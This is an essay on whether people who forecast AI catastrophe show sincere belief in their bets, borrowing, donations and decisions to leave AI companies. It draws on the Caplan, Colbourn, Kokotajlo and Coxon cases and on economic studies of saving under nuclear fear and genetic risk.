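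It's easy to forget in this comparison that the bet's $200 rises with inflation. If inflation averaged 2.5%, Yudkowsky would owe about $276 in 2030 dollars. An ordinary $100 loan at 6% would be considerably cheaper, growing to $213 over the 13 years. One participant in a 2022 online discussion of Caplan's method calculated the $213 but overlooked inflation, and so judged the loan about as good as the bet.

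Conversely, someone who can borrow only at high rates might accept the bet even if she thought AI was perfectly safe. If she pays 20% on a credit card, she could use Caplan's $100 to reduce that debt and come out ahead. So if a forecaster with good credit refuses the bet, and a sceptic with bad credit would have accepted it, their choices reflect their borrowing rates. The forecaster's probability still matters if she has already borrowed everything she can get at better rates, so the participant in the 2022 discussion went a little too far in concluding that such bets reveal nothing about belief.

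Some readers told Colbourn to get a loan instead of betting, and one estimated that Colbourn could borrow €10,000 and repay about €15,000 after four years. Grilo replied that someone who would gain from the bet, but turns it down because a bank offers better terms, should keep borrowing from the bank until the next loan is as expensive as the bet, then take the bet as well. A forecaster who says she refused Caplan's offer because loans are cheaper therefore has to explain why she hasn't taken out those loans.

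Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that people who took their own pessimism seriously "obviously" would. That isn't obvious for moderate forecasters. Suppose a bank charges 12% on an unsecured loan and inflation is 2.5%. By the break-even formula of Chow and colleagues, borrowing pays only if the annual chance of doom is above about 8.5%, or 59% over ten years. A forecaster who puts the ten-year chance at 10% or 20% would lose money by borrowing. Caplan's demand is fair to someone like Bloom's professor, provided the professor can find a lender.

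### Who would lend the money?

The main reply to Caplan concerns liquidity, the ability to get hold of money to spend. One writer argued in 2026 that the forecaster has two options. If she spends the sceptic's money, he has no reason to expect her to have enough left to repay him. If she sets aside the repayment, she can't use that money before the end.

Suppose the sceptic pays the forecaster $10,000 and asks her to lock up the $20,000 that she might owe. She then has $10,000 less to spend than she would without the bet, even if she is right and the world ends. She could set aside a smaller sum and let it grow, but this helps only if it earns more than the bet's implied interest rate. For the 2017 bet, with savings earning 2% after inflation, she would have to lock up $155 to receive $100. Yudkowsky made the same objection when Colbourn was discussing how to guarantee a bet. A sceptic can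 ask for partial security, but if he wants more than half of the repayment held in cash, the forecaster has nothing extra to spend.

The same writer also claimed, much less convincingly, that the winner would have only a brief and mostly useless period to spend the money. The sceptic pays at the start, so Yudkowsky has had his $100 since 2017 and may have it until 2030. The objection would be stronger for a bet made a few months before the expected end.

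Colbourn tried to use a house as security, which seems better than using cash because the owner can go on living in it. He said he could sell a rental house in Manchester to cover a large bet, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably wouldn't enforce a contract pledging it. Another reader thought the law might treat such a bet as a mortgage, subject to lending rules and perhaps a limit on interest. Colbourn had also failed to get an ordinary mortgage on the property. He had assets, but his income was small and irregular, and he said banks cared only about income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at around 10%, but the rate could rise, and he risked losing the assets he pledged.

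Another suggestion was to give the forecaster an extra year after the deadline to earn the repayment, so that she could spend everything before the deadline and repay the sceptic out of later wages. This works in theory, but the sceptic's only security would be the forecaster's future pay. Lenders make few such loans, because a borrower who can't repay can declare bankruptcy. The forecaster might also have chosen a low-paid job or neglected her career because she didn't expect to need it.

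The liquidity reply therefore explains well why forecasters don't have enormous debts, but it poorly explains refusing a small bet, since Caplan sent both of his opponents money without asking for security. It also doesn't explain why a forecaster keeps large savings. If she has $200,000 in an account she can draw on, she doesn't need a lender to spend an extra $20,000 this year. Spending savings and borrowing both move money from later to now, but they are different tests because only a borrower has to convince someone that she will repay it.

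Sceptics have also been slow to lend. Before his agreement with Grilo, Colbourn had spent nearly a year on the social network X offering to take any sum up to $250,000 and repay double after five years. He found one taker, for about $30. Caplan wrote in 2026 that nobody except Yudkowsky had tried to make the bet with him until Colbourn did, but Colbourn had said in 2024 that he had been trying to interest Caplan without success. Caplan may not have seen the messages. Either way, the shortage of prepaid bets isn't good evidence that forecasters are avoiding them.

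### Why Colbourn wanted a large stake

Colbourn said he bet €10,000 because he thought another small bet like Yudkowsky's $100 one would have little effect. He also said he wanted to back his views with money and show other people how serious he was about the danger. The bet would be a success, in his view, if the publicity persuaded even one more person to take AI doom as seriously as he did, so he would have preferred an opponent who dismissed the danger altogether, such as an effective accelerationist (someone who wants to build powerful AI as fast as possible). Several readers of Grilo's post offered to bet against him, one for a six-figure sum, but most belonged to the same community as Colbourn and already took AI risk seriously.

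He also thought that a donation to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than one twice as large in 2028. He expected his start-up investments and cryptocurrency to more than double over the period if the world survived.

Each of the last two reasons would justify the bet even if Colbourn were certain to repay. Someone who can double his money in under four years should be happy to borrow at 21%, and so should a donor who thinks early money is worth more than twice as much as late money. Colbourn put the chance that doom would cancel the debt at about 50%, at which the bet roughly breaks even in cash. Grilo notes that Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, so Colbourn expected to lose a little on average.

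The bet is good evidence that Colbourn cares a great deal about AI risk, because he thought PauseAI's work was urgent enough to justify expensive borrowing. It is weak evidence of his probability, because we can't work back from the terms to a number without knowing what he expected from his investments, and we know that only because he told us.

His later bet with Caplan raises a similar difficulty. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, gave a 10% chance of AGI arriving that year. If the chance stayed at 10% a year and AGI still had a 90% chance of causing doom, he would see about a 29% chance of doom before Caplan's deadline. That is below the break-even figure at any discount rate up to about 10%, so on these assumptions he would seem to be betting against his own forecast. But people who expect AGI soon usually think the yearly chance is rising, and if Colbourn expected a steep rise,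 the bet could be fair. Even at 29%, his expected loss would be only about $105, a low price for an announcement on Caplan's blog.

### Bets on events short of doom

Bettors can also avoid the problem of dead winners by betting on something that would happen while people are still alive to pay. Caplan describes one such bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks AI will transform the world economy but isn't sure whether for better or worse. He wins $5,000 if world output, adjusted for inflation, is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it in any year through 2044. Otherwise he pays Caplan $1,000.

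Output would have to grow by about 7% a year for twenty years to reach four times its 2024 level. At 3% a year it wouldn't double. Karnofsky risks one dollar to win five, so if money keeps its value, he should think he has at least a one in six chance of winning. Caplan is the judge, and he has promised to count strange kinds of production that official statistics might miss, such as AI systems building things in space for their own purposes. If either man dies before the result is clear, no money changes hands.

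In the largest of these bets, made in August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho (Moll, 2026, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*). MacAskill's side wins if American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year at any point before the end of 2033. No third party holds the stakes, so the bettors rely on their reputations to make sure everyone pays. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

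The implied probability is 20% if an extra dollar stays as useful to the bettor as it is now, but it would become less useful if a boom made her richer. The terms limit this problem by making the losers pay as soon as the official figures show the first qualifying quarter. If a bettor with *γ* = 2 were 15% richer by then, an extra dollar would be worth about a quarter less to her, and her break-even probability would rise from 20% to about 25%. If she had to wait until AGI had made everyone ten times richer, her break-even probability would be 96%.

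We can learn much more from these bets about whether someone expects AI to transform the economy than about whether they expect doom. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of sudden doom before 2034, a 10% chance of a boom first, and a 30% chance of neither. Moll's terms are good for her because the boom has a one in four chance in the futures where somebody pays. Another person sees no chance of doom, a 25% chance of a boom, and a 75% chance of neither. For each dollar he expects to stake and settle, the bet is as good for him as it is for her. Both would sign, and we couldn't tell from the bet which of them feared extinction.

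Some people who expect doom should even take Moll's side and bet against the boom, because they expect AI to kill everyone before it has had much effect on output. In an exchange with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky said that the world economy doubling within four years before the end looked more likely on Christiano's view than on his own.

People who think AI is overhyped can make similar bets. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus bet $5,000 against $25,000 on whether there will be a crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt wins if two of three things happen, one of which is that Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter. He looks almost certain to lose, since Fortune reported that this revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026. As with a short position, we can't tell from a bet on a crash whether the person making it fears powerful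 AI or doubts that it is coming.

The writer who described the liquidity dilemma proposed betting on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a ban on new data centres. Money would be more useful to a worried forecaster if the ban passed, because she would be more likely to live long enough to spend it. Suppose she gives the ban a 10% chance, and thinks humanity has an 80% chance of surviving with it and 30% without it. She should bet on the ban if she can win more than

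(0.9 × 0.3)/(0.1 × 0.8) = 3.4

dollars for each dollar she risks. Someone who expects to survive either way would need nine dollars. If she accepts four, she looks as though she gives the ban at least a 20% chance, but an observer who knew that she really gave it 10% could infer that she thinks it would save lives.

This is a clever way to reveal a forecaster's fear through a bet that can pay out. But the observer has to believe that her 10% estimate is sincere, and a sceptic who doubts her sincerity about doom may doubt that too. The calculation also changes if she mainly cares about funding AI safety work, because that money might do little good if an excellent policy had already passed or if no policy had any hope. A large bet that a ban will pass would also give whoever took the other side a reason to campaign against it.

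### When reputation is worth more than the money

One commenter under Caplan's 2017 post complained that the stakes were trivial. Someone who gave doom no chance, and discounted the future at 2% a year, would have lost about $55 in today's money by taking Yudkowsky's side. Many campaigners would pay that for the attention. On the same assumptions, the loss would be about $215 in Colbourn's bet with Caplan and €8,600 in his bet with Grilo. The last sum would put off most people who don't mean what they say, though it's less of a sacrifice for Colbourn, who expected to be worth at least $500,000 by 2027 if AI hadn't upended everything.

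Publicity can make even a large loss worthwhile. In 2023 the investor Balaji Srinivasan conceded a million-dollar bet that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days. One reader of Grilo's post cited it as an example of a bad habit in which people make bets they expect to lose money on, present them as statements of belief, and hope the attention for their cause will make up for the loss. The reader credited Colbourn with being unusually open about doing this.

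A forecaster who cares about her future reputation also risks more than money in such a bet. If humans are still alive in 2030, newspapers can report that Yudkowsky lost a bet on the end of the world, which would probably hurt him more than paying $200. The biologist Paul Ehrlich lost a bet on metal prices to the economist Julian Simon in 1990, and people still bring it up against him.

But the bet affects the forecaster's reputation on the same schedule as her money. She gets attention now and is embarrassed only if the world survives. An insincere campaigner who needs attention this year might accept the bet too, especially if she expects people to have forgotten it by the deadline. A short bet with clear terms is harder for her to accept, because she will soon have to face the same audience.

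A bet on doom puts Caplan's reputation at even less risk. He once reported winning all 20 bets that had come due, and argued that such a record almost certainly shows superior knowledge and judgment. A doom bet can only improve that record, because nobody would survive to record a loss. His bets on economic growth and AI progress can damage it, and in *Explosive Growth Bet* he admits that the AI researcher Matthew Barnett will probably beat him on an earlier bet about AI.

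Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls a bet "a tax on bullshit", but adds that neither side of Moll's bet seems to be bluffing. Betting discourages insincerity best in a case like Moll's, because the sums are large, either side can lose, and the losers should be alive to pay. It works badly for a $100 bet on extinction. Someone who accepts such a bet may be taking a very small loss in return for a lot of publicity, and someone who refuses may simply be able to borrow on better terms elsewhere. Caplan points out in *Truth Serum* that anyone can offer terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept them. Before counting a refusal against a forecaster, a critic should therefore check that the terms would have been good for her if she believed what she said.

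## Donations, careers and forgone pay

Grilo's €10,000 went straight to PauseAI, so Colbourn never had it to spend. Most of the tests so far assume that a forecaster who expects doom will want to spend money on herself while she can. But someone who cares about everyone's survival would rather pay for work that makes doom less likely. She would skip the last holiday that a selfish person might take, so her standard of living would look ordinary to a critic.

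### How much a gift could be worth

Suppose that a $10,000 gift to AI safety research cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. American government agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide which safety measures are worth paying for. At that value, the gift provides the giver with only about one cent's worth of protection, too little to justify it on selfish grounds, but it is worth about $80 million across eight billion people. Even a modestly altruistic person could therefore find the gift worth making, since she would only need to value a stranger's life at $1,250.

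Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the same $10 million value of a life to a whole country's spending. At that value, an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this calculation. Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more government spending on preventing catastrophes, whether or not we count people who don't exist yet.

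A selfish forecaster who is sincerely afraid should vote for the spending but donate nothing. Jones is describing a payment of thousands of dollars a year that everyone makes together, so each person is protected by everyone else's money too. A forecaster who gives $5,000 alone buys herself half a cent of protection at the rate in my illustration.

The rate in the illustration may be too generous, since it implies that $100 billion would cut the risk by a percentage point. Jones assumes that spending is much less effective. In his baseline case, money can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove a quarter of it. Proportionally, $10,000 would reduce the risk by a little under one in a trillion. Even so, the gift would be worth about $70,000 across eight billion people, or seven times its cost.

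The baseline model in Jones's March 2025 draft gives an optimal spending level of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which looks too high by his own figures. That would cost the average American about $134,000 and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 to her at $10 million per life. An altruist can still easily justify the spending, because she also counts the billions of people outside America.

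The value of a gift depends on how much it lowers the risk, and a high risk isn't necessarily easier to lower. A forecaster who puts doom at 5% and trusts researchers to lower it should give generously, while one who puts it at 99% and thinks nothing can help should give nothing and spend the money on the holiday. So we can't infer a forecaster's probability from her donations, and Bloom's professor could use the altruistic reply only if he thought there was still something worth funding.

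A lack of donations doesn't show much either, because people can evidently accept that a danger is real and still spend much less on it than the usual value of a life would justify. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, responds to Jones with the example of asteroids, whose danger astronomers can estimate fairly well. She calculates that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark, even though 60% of Americans in one survey wanted it to be NASA's highest priority. She suggests that people may struggle to judge very small risks, and that countries may hope others will pay.

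### What the reply predicts

If we apply the altruistic reply carelessly, any forecaster with an ordinary life could excuse herself by claiming to be thinking of others. But the money she doesn't spend on herself has to go somewhere. If her giving and her work are also what they would have been without the forecast, the reply fails.

A gift that arrives after AGI is probably too late to affect how AGI turns out, so a donor's forecast should affect when she gives. Suppose she can give $10,000 now or invest it at 5% above inflation and give about $16,300 in ten years. If she sees a 50% chance that AGI arrives first, the later gift is worth about $8,100 on average, so she should give now. If she sees a 10% chance, it is worth about $14,700, and she should wait. The break-even chance is 39%, so anyone who thinks AGI will probably arrive within ten years should give early, unless she expects unusually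 good returns or much better charities later.

An altruist with a high probability of doom should also draw down savings that she would otherwise have left for old age. Altruism can explain why she isn't living extravagantly, but it doesn't explain voluntary pension payments. She has the same reasons as a selfish person to stop making them, and the further reason that money locked in a pension until 2060 can't pay for safety research in 2027. She may still want some cash if her work for the cause is badly paid or insecure.

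Taking a lower-paid job can cost far more than most people could afford to donate. Quartz reports that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A researcher who turned down an offer like that to work for a nonprofit would in effect be giving away more than a million dollars a year, but her bank statements wouldn't show it as a donation. This pay counts as forgone only if she actually had the offer.

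### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and forecast AI progress for its governance team. When he quit in April 2024, he thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. According to a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused. He valued his shares at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and was prepared to lose all of them.

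Kokotajlo has confirmed that he kept his vested equity. After a public outcry in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel theirs whether or not they had signed, as VCPost's *OpenAI Revokes Decision to Not Pay Former Employees* (2024) reports. This hardly weakens the evidence of his sincerity, which depends on the loss he expected when he refused to sign. He may have seen some chance of keeping the shares, though. One participant in a LessWrong discussion started by simeon_c doubted that OpenAI's threat would hold up in court.

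In the same discussion, Kokotajlo explained that he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI. Somebody asked whether he would have done more good by signing and donating the money he would have kept. Another participant thought not, arguing that people who have promised not to criticise OpenAI shouldn't lead AI safety organisations or work on AI policy, and that Kokotajlo had a good chance of doing one of these.

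His refusal is strong evidence that he cared about something other than money, but we can't infer his 70% estimate from it. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, giving up $1.7 million is worthwhile as long as speaking freely cuts the chance of extinction by at least one in 47 billion. An altruist who put the chance of doom at 2% could easily have made the same choice, and so could someone who didn't fear extinction but was angry at how the company treated its staff.

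Kokotajlo's forecast also lowered the value to him of the shares he gave up. Assuming that catastrophe would soon follow AGI and make money useless, he saw about a 35% chance that the shares would be worth nothing to him within a few years. An insincere researcher who privately thought AI was safe would have been giving up their full value, and so had more reason to sign.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

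Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic in 2026. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios notes that other researchers who quit over safety had usually worked for years before leaving, and had presumably kept their shares.

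Axios doesn't say what Coxon's shares would have been worth. As a very rough guide, six months of stock at OpenAI's 2025 average would come to $750,000. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that most of Coxon's former colleagues had just become multimillionaires.

Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, though. At Stanford on 9 November, a professor asked him why he hadn't given them up. "I like money, bro," he replied, and agreed that it was blood money. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he also said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. This answer is consistent with expecting disaster, but it fits less well with his view that only political action will slow AI companies down, since political campaigns need money.

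A few days later, after people on social media had mocked him, Coxon pledged to give the full value of his shares to AI safety organisations. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he hadn't named any of them. The pledge would have been better evidence if he had made it before he was mocked. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and Coxon fears that highly dangerous AI systems could exist by the end of that year. If he has to wait for the listing to sell his shares, then by his own forecast the money may arrive too late to do much good.

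Of the two things Coxon did, leaving two months before his shares were due is much harder to explain by self-interest. But an altruist could have stayed the two months and given the shares away. Coxon's decision to leave makes sense if he thought the warning was urgent, or that people would believe him more if he had no stake in Anthropic.

### Attention and new careers

Someone who quits a famous company with a warning may gain fame in return. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and senators from both parties were soon talking about AI risk. A researcher might give up some shares for that much fame even without believing the warning.

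He would have been taking a big gamble, though. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with earlier resignations. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, drew 6.1 million views in 2024 with a similar message. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about one million in 48 hours. Coxon could reasonably have expected something in that range, and he later said he was very surprised by the response. Lichtenberg attributes much of the response to timing, because the public had turned against data centres that year. So we can infer little about Coxon's motives from the size of his audience.

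A resignation can also lead to a new career. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose scenario *AI 2027* made him much better known than he had been at OpenAI. Coxon also plans to work for a nonprofit, but he told the Stanford audience that he was unsure he had been right to leave and might return to an AI company. If that option is really open, he gave up his shares and some months of pay, but not his career.

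A worried researcher who resigned quietly would get no fame, so her forgone pay would be better evidence of sincerity than Coxon's, but hardly anyone would hear about it.

### Staying at an AI company

Even if leaving an AI lab shows that a researcher is sincere, staying doesn't necessarily mean that she isn't. A safety researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone has an obvious reason to work where people are building it. Evan Hubinger, for example, publicly supported Coxon's claim and still works at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

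A researcher who believes AGI is dangerous, one who thinks the danger is nonsense, and one who never thinks about it and likes earning over a million dollars a year all have good reasons to stay. They would do the same work for the same pay, so the job is almost no evidence of what any of them believes.

Shares in an AI company are just as ambiguous. An employee receives them as part of her pay rather than choosing to buy them, as an outsider does with Nvidia shares, and she may not be free to sell them. Fortune (2026) describes a former OpenAI researcher who was trying not to think about his vested but locked-up equity in the company. If an employee can sell and doesn't, she may expect the price to rise, but an optimist would expect that too.

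An employee's donations are more informative when they could lower the value of the employee's own shares. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI workers' political donations lined up with Anthropic's politics instead of their own boss's. If the candidates they support would regulate AI companies more strictly, the donations could reduce the value of the donors' equity, which self-interest doesn't explain well. The donors might still want regulation because they worry about job losses or fraud, without expecting AI to cause a catastrophe.

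### Donors who would have given anyway

Many people who worry about AI are effective altruists, and many of those give away a tenth of their income whatever they think about AI. If one of them gives $10,000 to a safety group, the gift is mostly evidence that she is generous. It is better evidence that her forecast is sincere if she moved the money from malaria charities when her forecast changed, and better still if she also began giving a larger share of her income. The choice of charity can also mislead. Someone who didn't know about the bet would think Grilo paid PauseAI because he was worried about AI.

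Founders' pledges are also weak evidence of what they believe about AGI. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. A billionaire who keeps the other 20% can still buy almost anything he wants, and rich people with no particular views on AI have made similar promises. We could infer more about the founders' beliefs if we knew how much of the money will go towards preventing an AI catastrophe, and how soon.

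### Getting rich for the cause

A sceptic can accept that the forecaster is an altruist and still ask why she isn't trying to get rich. If she is right about AGI and the market is wrong, she could make the trades that Chow and colleagues describe and give the profits to AI safety. Larger donations would save more lives, so her altruism gives her more reason to profit from her forecast.

A forecaster who says she gives everything to the cause can't easily cite risk aversion as her reason for refusing a favourable bet. Risk aversion makes sense for money she plans to live on, but a second million dollars donated to a large cause can do nearly as much good as the first. She should therefore be willing to take risks with money she intends to donate that she would never take with her pension.

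This is a good answer to the altruistic reply, and the AI safety movement already relies on something similar. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the field's next wave of funding depends on two AI companies going public. People who expected AI to become hugely valuable have made fortunes from it, and some plan to fund work on its dangers.

The profits have to arrive before AGI to be of use to the cause. If the forecaster sees a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, $10,000 has to double in that time to be worth as much to the cause as a gift today, which takes a return of 7.2% a year above inflation. She might well expect that return from AI shares. If she puts the chance at 90%, the money has to grow tenfold, which takes about 26% a year.

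Owning a large stake in OpenAI could also make a campaigner less persuasive, as Coxon found at Stanford. The campaigner has to keep explaining why people should trust her, and for some campaigners this might harm the cause more than the money from the shares would help it.

An altruist who expects AGI soon can reasonably give now or invest to give more later. If she says she is investing, a critic should ask when she plans to give the money away. If she expects AGI by 2032 but plans to give in 2045, she isn't acting on her forecast.

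## Studies of how closely money follows belief

Critics who ask about a forecaster's pension, shares or donations assume that people move their money when their beliefs change. Economists have tested this assumption on people who had little reason to lie about their beliefs, including followers of a prophecy, Americans who feared nuclear war, members of families with a fatal gene, and ordinary investors. Some changed their choices completely, while others said they faced a terrible risk but kept living as if they didn't.

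### A prophecy with a date

Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, announced that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered some of his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, about four weeks later, after the predicted date (*The economics of faith*, 2016). The economists made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but hadn't set a date.

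Nearly all of Camping's followers preferred the $5, even to $500. The Adventists were willing to wait for much smaller sums.

Most of the factors that make a forecaster's finances hard to interpret don't apply here. The followers didn't need a lender, since nobody asked them to repay anything. The sums were too small for risk aversion to matter, and the choice required no knowledge of finance. Some followers may have been impatient or doubted that the economists would pay, but the Adventists had the same reasons to take the $5. The main difference was that only the followers expected the world to end before the later payment.

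We can estimate how sure the followers were. If money is useless after the date, a follower who prefers $5 now to $500 later must think she has less than a 1% chance of being around to spend the $500. If she also thinks there is only a 50% chance that the economists will pay, she must still be more than 98% sure of the prophecy.

The economists' own theory complicates this result. They treat faith as something people demand, following Pascal's wager, in which the promised reward for believing is so large that belief is worthwhile even if God is unlikely to exist. A follower with serious doubts might still have turned down the $500 because choosing it felt like a betrayal of God, and $500 is very little compared with heaven. The experiment therefore shows that the followers would give up money to act on the prophecy, but they may have thought it less probable than their choices suggest. The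 sample was also small, only a few dozen people.

A critic who made AGI forecasters the same offer would need a delay much longer than four weeks. The table shows the smallest later payment for which a forecaster should be willing to give up $5 now, assuming she thinks the danger is spread evenly over ten years and is otherwise perfectly patient.

| Chance of doom within ten years | Payment in four weeks | Payment in ten years |
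|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.00 | $5.56 |
| 50% | $5.03 | $10 |
| 99% | $5.18 | $500 |

Even Bloom's professor, who puts the chance of doom at 99%, should wait four weeks for an extra 18 cents. He would have to act like Camping's followers only if the second payment were ten years away. A ten-year offer would be a fair test for him, but it would work badly for someone at 50%, because people differ so much in patience. Someone with no fear of doom who discounts the future at 3% a year should wait ten years for $6.72, while someone who discounts it at 10% should hold out for about $13. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of a 50% chance of doom.

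### Fear of nuclear war

At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%. By 1989, only 29% did. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1992), Russett and Slemrod report these polls and ask whether the people who feared war saved less.

Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who said a nuclear war was more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings and more likely to be running them down. Their actual saving and their plans for future saving had both changed for the worse relative to those of less fearful people. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

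This gives the sceptics some support, because people's statements about a catastrophe predicted what they did with their money. The respondents also had no obvious motive to exaggerate, since telling a pollster that war was likely would not make them famous. It was not obvious in advance that fear of war would reduce saving, since people who expected to survive a war had a reason to save more.

But it's hard to tell whether the fear caused the low saving. Someone who feels she has no control over her life may fear war and also see little point in saving, even though neither attitude causes the other. Asking about psychological traits helps only if the questions cover the right ones. The October survey also came two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, when the American economy was in recession, so people worried about war may have been worried about their jobs as well.

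Other studies used national data. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, proposed that a greater threat of nuclear war makes people plan less far ahead and less willing to put off spending. He tested this by adding measures of the threat to a standard statistical model of postwar American saving. Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings*, repeated the test with a better series of opinion polls and a measure of expert opinion from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock. They found that expecting war significantly reduced saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

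Results like these are fragile because national saving depends on so many other things. Americans saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983, even though the proportion who thought a world war was at least 50% likely had fallen by almost half. Fear of war could still have reduced saving in 1983 if something else reduced it further by 1989, but we would have to trust the statistical model to separate the two effects.

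*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compares twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984. It estimates that net private saving is 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who think a world war is likely is 10 points higher. That estimate is suspiciously large, because if only the extra 10% of people changed their behaviour, each would have to reduce their saving by about 41% of an average income. Most people save much less than that, so they would have to run down their savings or borrow.

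By the saving rule from the section on theory, a 30-year-old who earns $80,000 a year and sees a 39% chance of doom within a decade should spend an extra $10,000 (12.5% of her pay) if the danger then ends, or $50,000 (62.5%) if it continues. A response of 41% is therefore possible for someone who expects to die, follows the formula closely and can borrow. It isn't very plausible for a typical person who told a pollster that a war was likely, and who might well have expected to survive it. Perhaps fear also spread among people who didn't call war likely, or perhaps the countries differed in some way that the study didn't measure.

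A relationship like this can be real and still be a weak guide to what any one person believes. Suppose 60% of people who don't fear a nuclear war save money, compared with 50% of those who do. A large survey would easily detect the difference. But half of the people who fear a war would still be saving, and a critic who called those savers insincere would be wrong about all of them.

### A gene that kills in middle age

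Huntington's disease is closer to the kind of risk a selfish forecaster of doom should care about, because it threatens the person's own life and the odds are known. It usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50, gradually destroys control of the body and mind, and kills about 20 years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and everyone who inherits it eventually becomes ill. Since the 1990s, a blood test costing $200 to $300 has been able to show definitively whether someone has the gene.

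*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) used records of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington disease and hadn't taken the genetic test for it when they joined the study. Researchers interviewed them about every nine months for up to ten years, and at each visit a clinician examined them for signs of the disease without telling them the result. Only about 7% took the test during that time.

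The participants also estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. Untested people put it at 43% on average, which looks sensible for a group whose initial risk was 50%. But they barely raised their estimates as symptoms appeared. Among untested people whose clinicians were more than 99% sure that they had the disease, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% said there was no chance.

Participants periodically reported whether they had retired, made a major change to their finances, or made other big changes in the past year. The next table compares them with people who had learned from the test that they didn't carry the gene. Each figure is the percentage-point difference in the chance of reporting the change in a given year, adjusted for age, sex and education. People in the middle column had symptoms that implied a risk above 90%.

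| Change in the past year | Unsure, no symptoms | Unsure, marked symptoms | Sure they carry the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | −0.7 | +3.2 | +5.8 |
| Major financial change | +0.2 | +1.2 | +15.8 |
| Change in recreation | −4.8 | +1.0 | +11.7 |
| All the behaviours studied, combined | −0.6 | +1.9 | +10.2 |

People who were sure they carried the gene behaved very differently from people who knew they didn't. People at 50% behaved like people with no risk, though they would have fallen about halfway between the two groups if behaviour followed probability smoothly. Of these changes, only retirement rose noticeably among those with marked symptoms.

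The evidence is weaker for money than for the other changes. For finances, the study's margin of error is just wide enough to allow that untested people without symptoms responded about half as strongly as the certain carriers, though the combined figures rule out a halfway response. Oster and colleagues also warn that "major financial change" is vague. It includes borrowing, but a participant could have ticked the same box after emptying a pension or starting one.

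These people said they had roughly a 40% chance of carrying a fatal gene, and they had no audience to impress. A critic who applied Bloom's test and looked only at when they retired and how they arranged their finances would have wrongly concluded that they didn't believe they were at risk.

### Why people at risk behaved as if they were healthy

Oster and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people partly choose what to believe. Someone who expects a long, healthy life enjoys looking forward to it, even if she turns out to be wrong. But in the model she also has to act on that belief, which may lead her to make the wrong decisions. She stays optimistic as long as the pleasure of anticipation outweighs the expected harm from those mistakes. If she took the test, she could no longer choose what to believe about her health.

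In the model, behaviour can change abruptly. Suppose that making the wrong plans harms a person at risk of illness 90% as much as being ill does, and that she gives pleasant anticipation 80% of the weight she gives to what really happens. By the model's formula, she should live as if healthy until her true risk passes 92%, then switch to the plans of a sick person.

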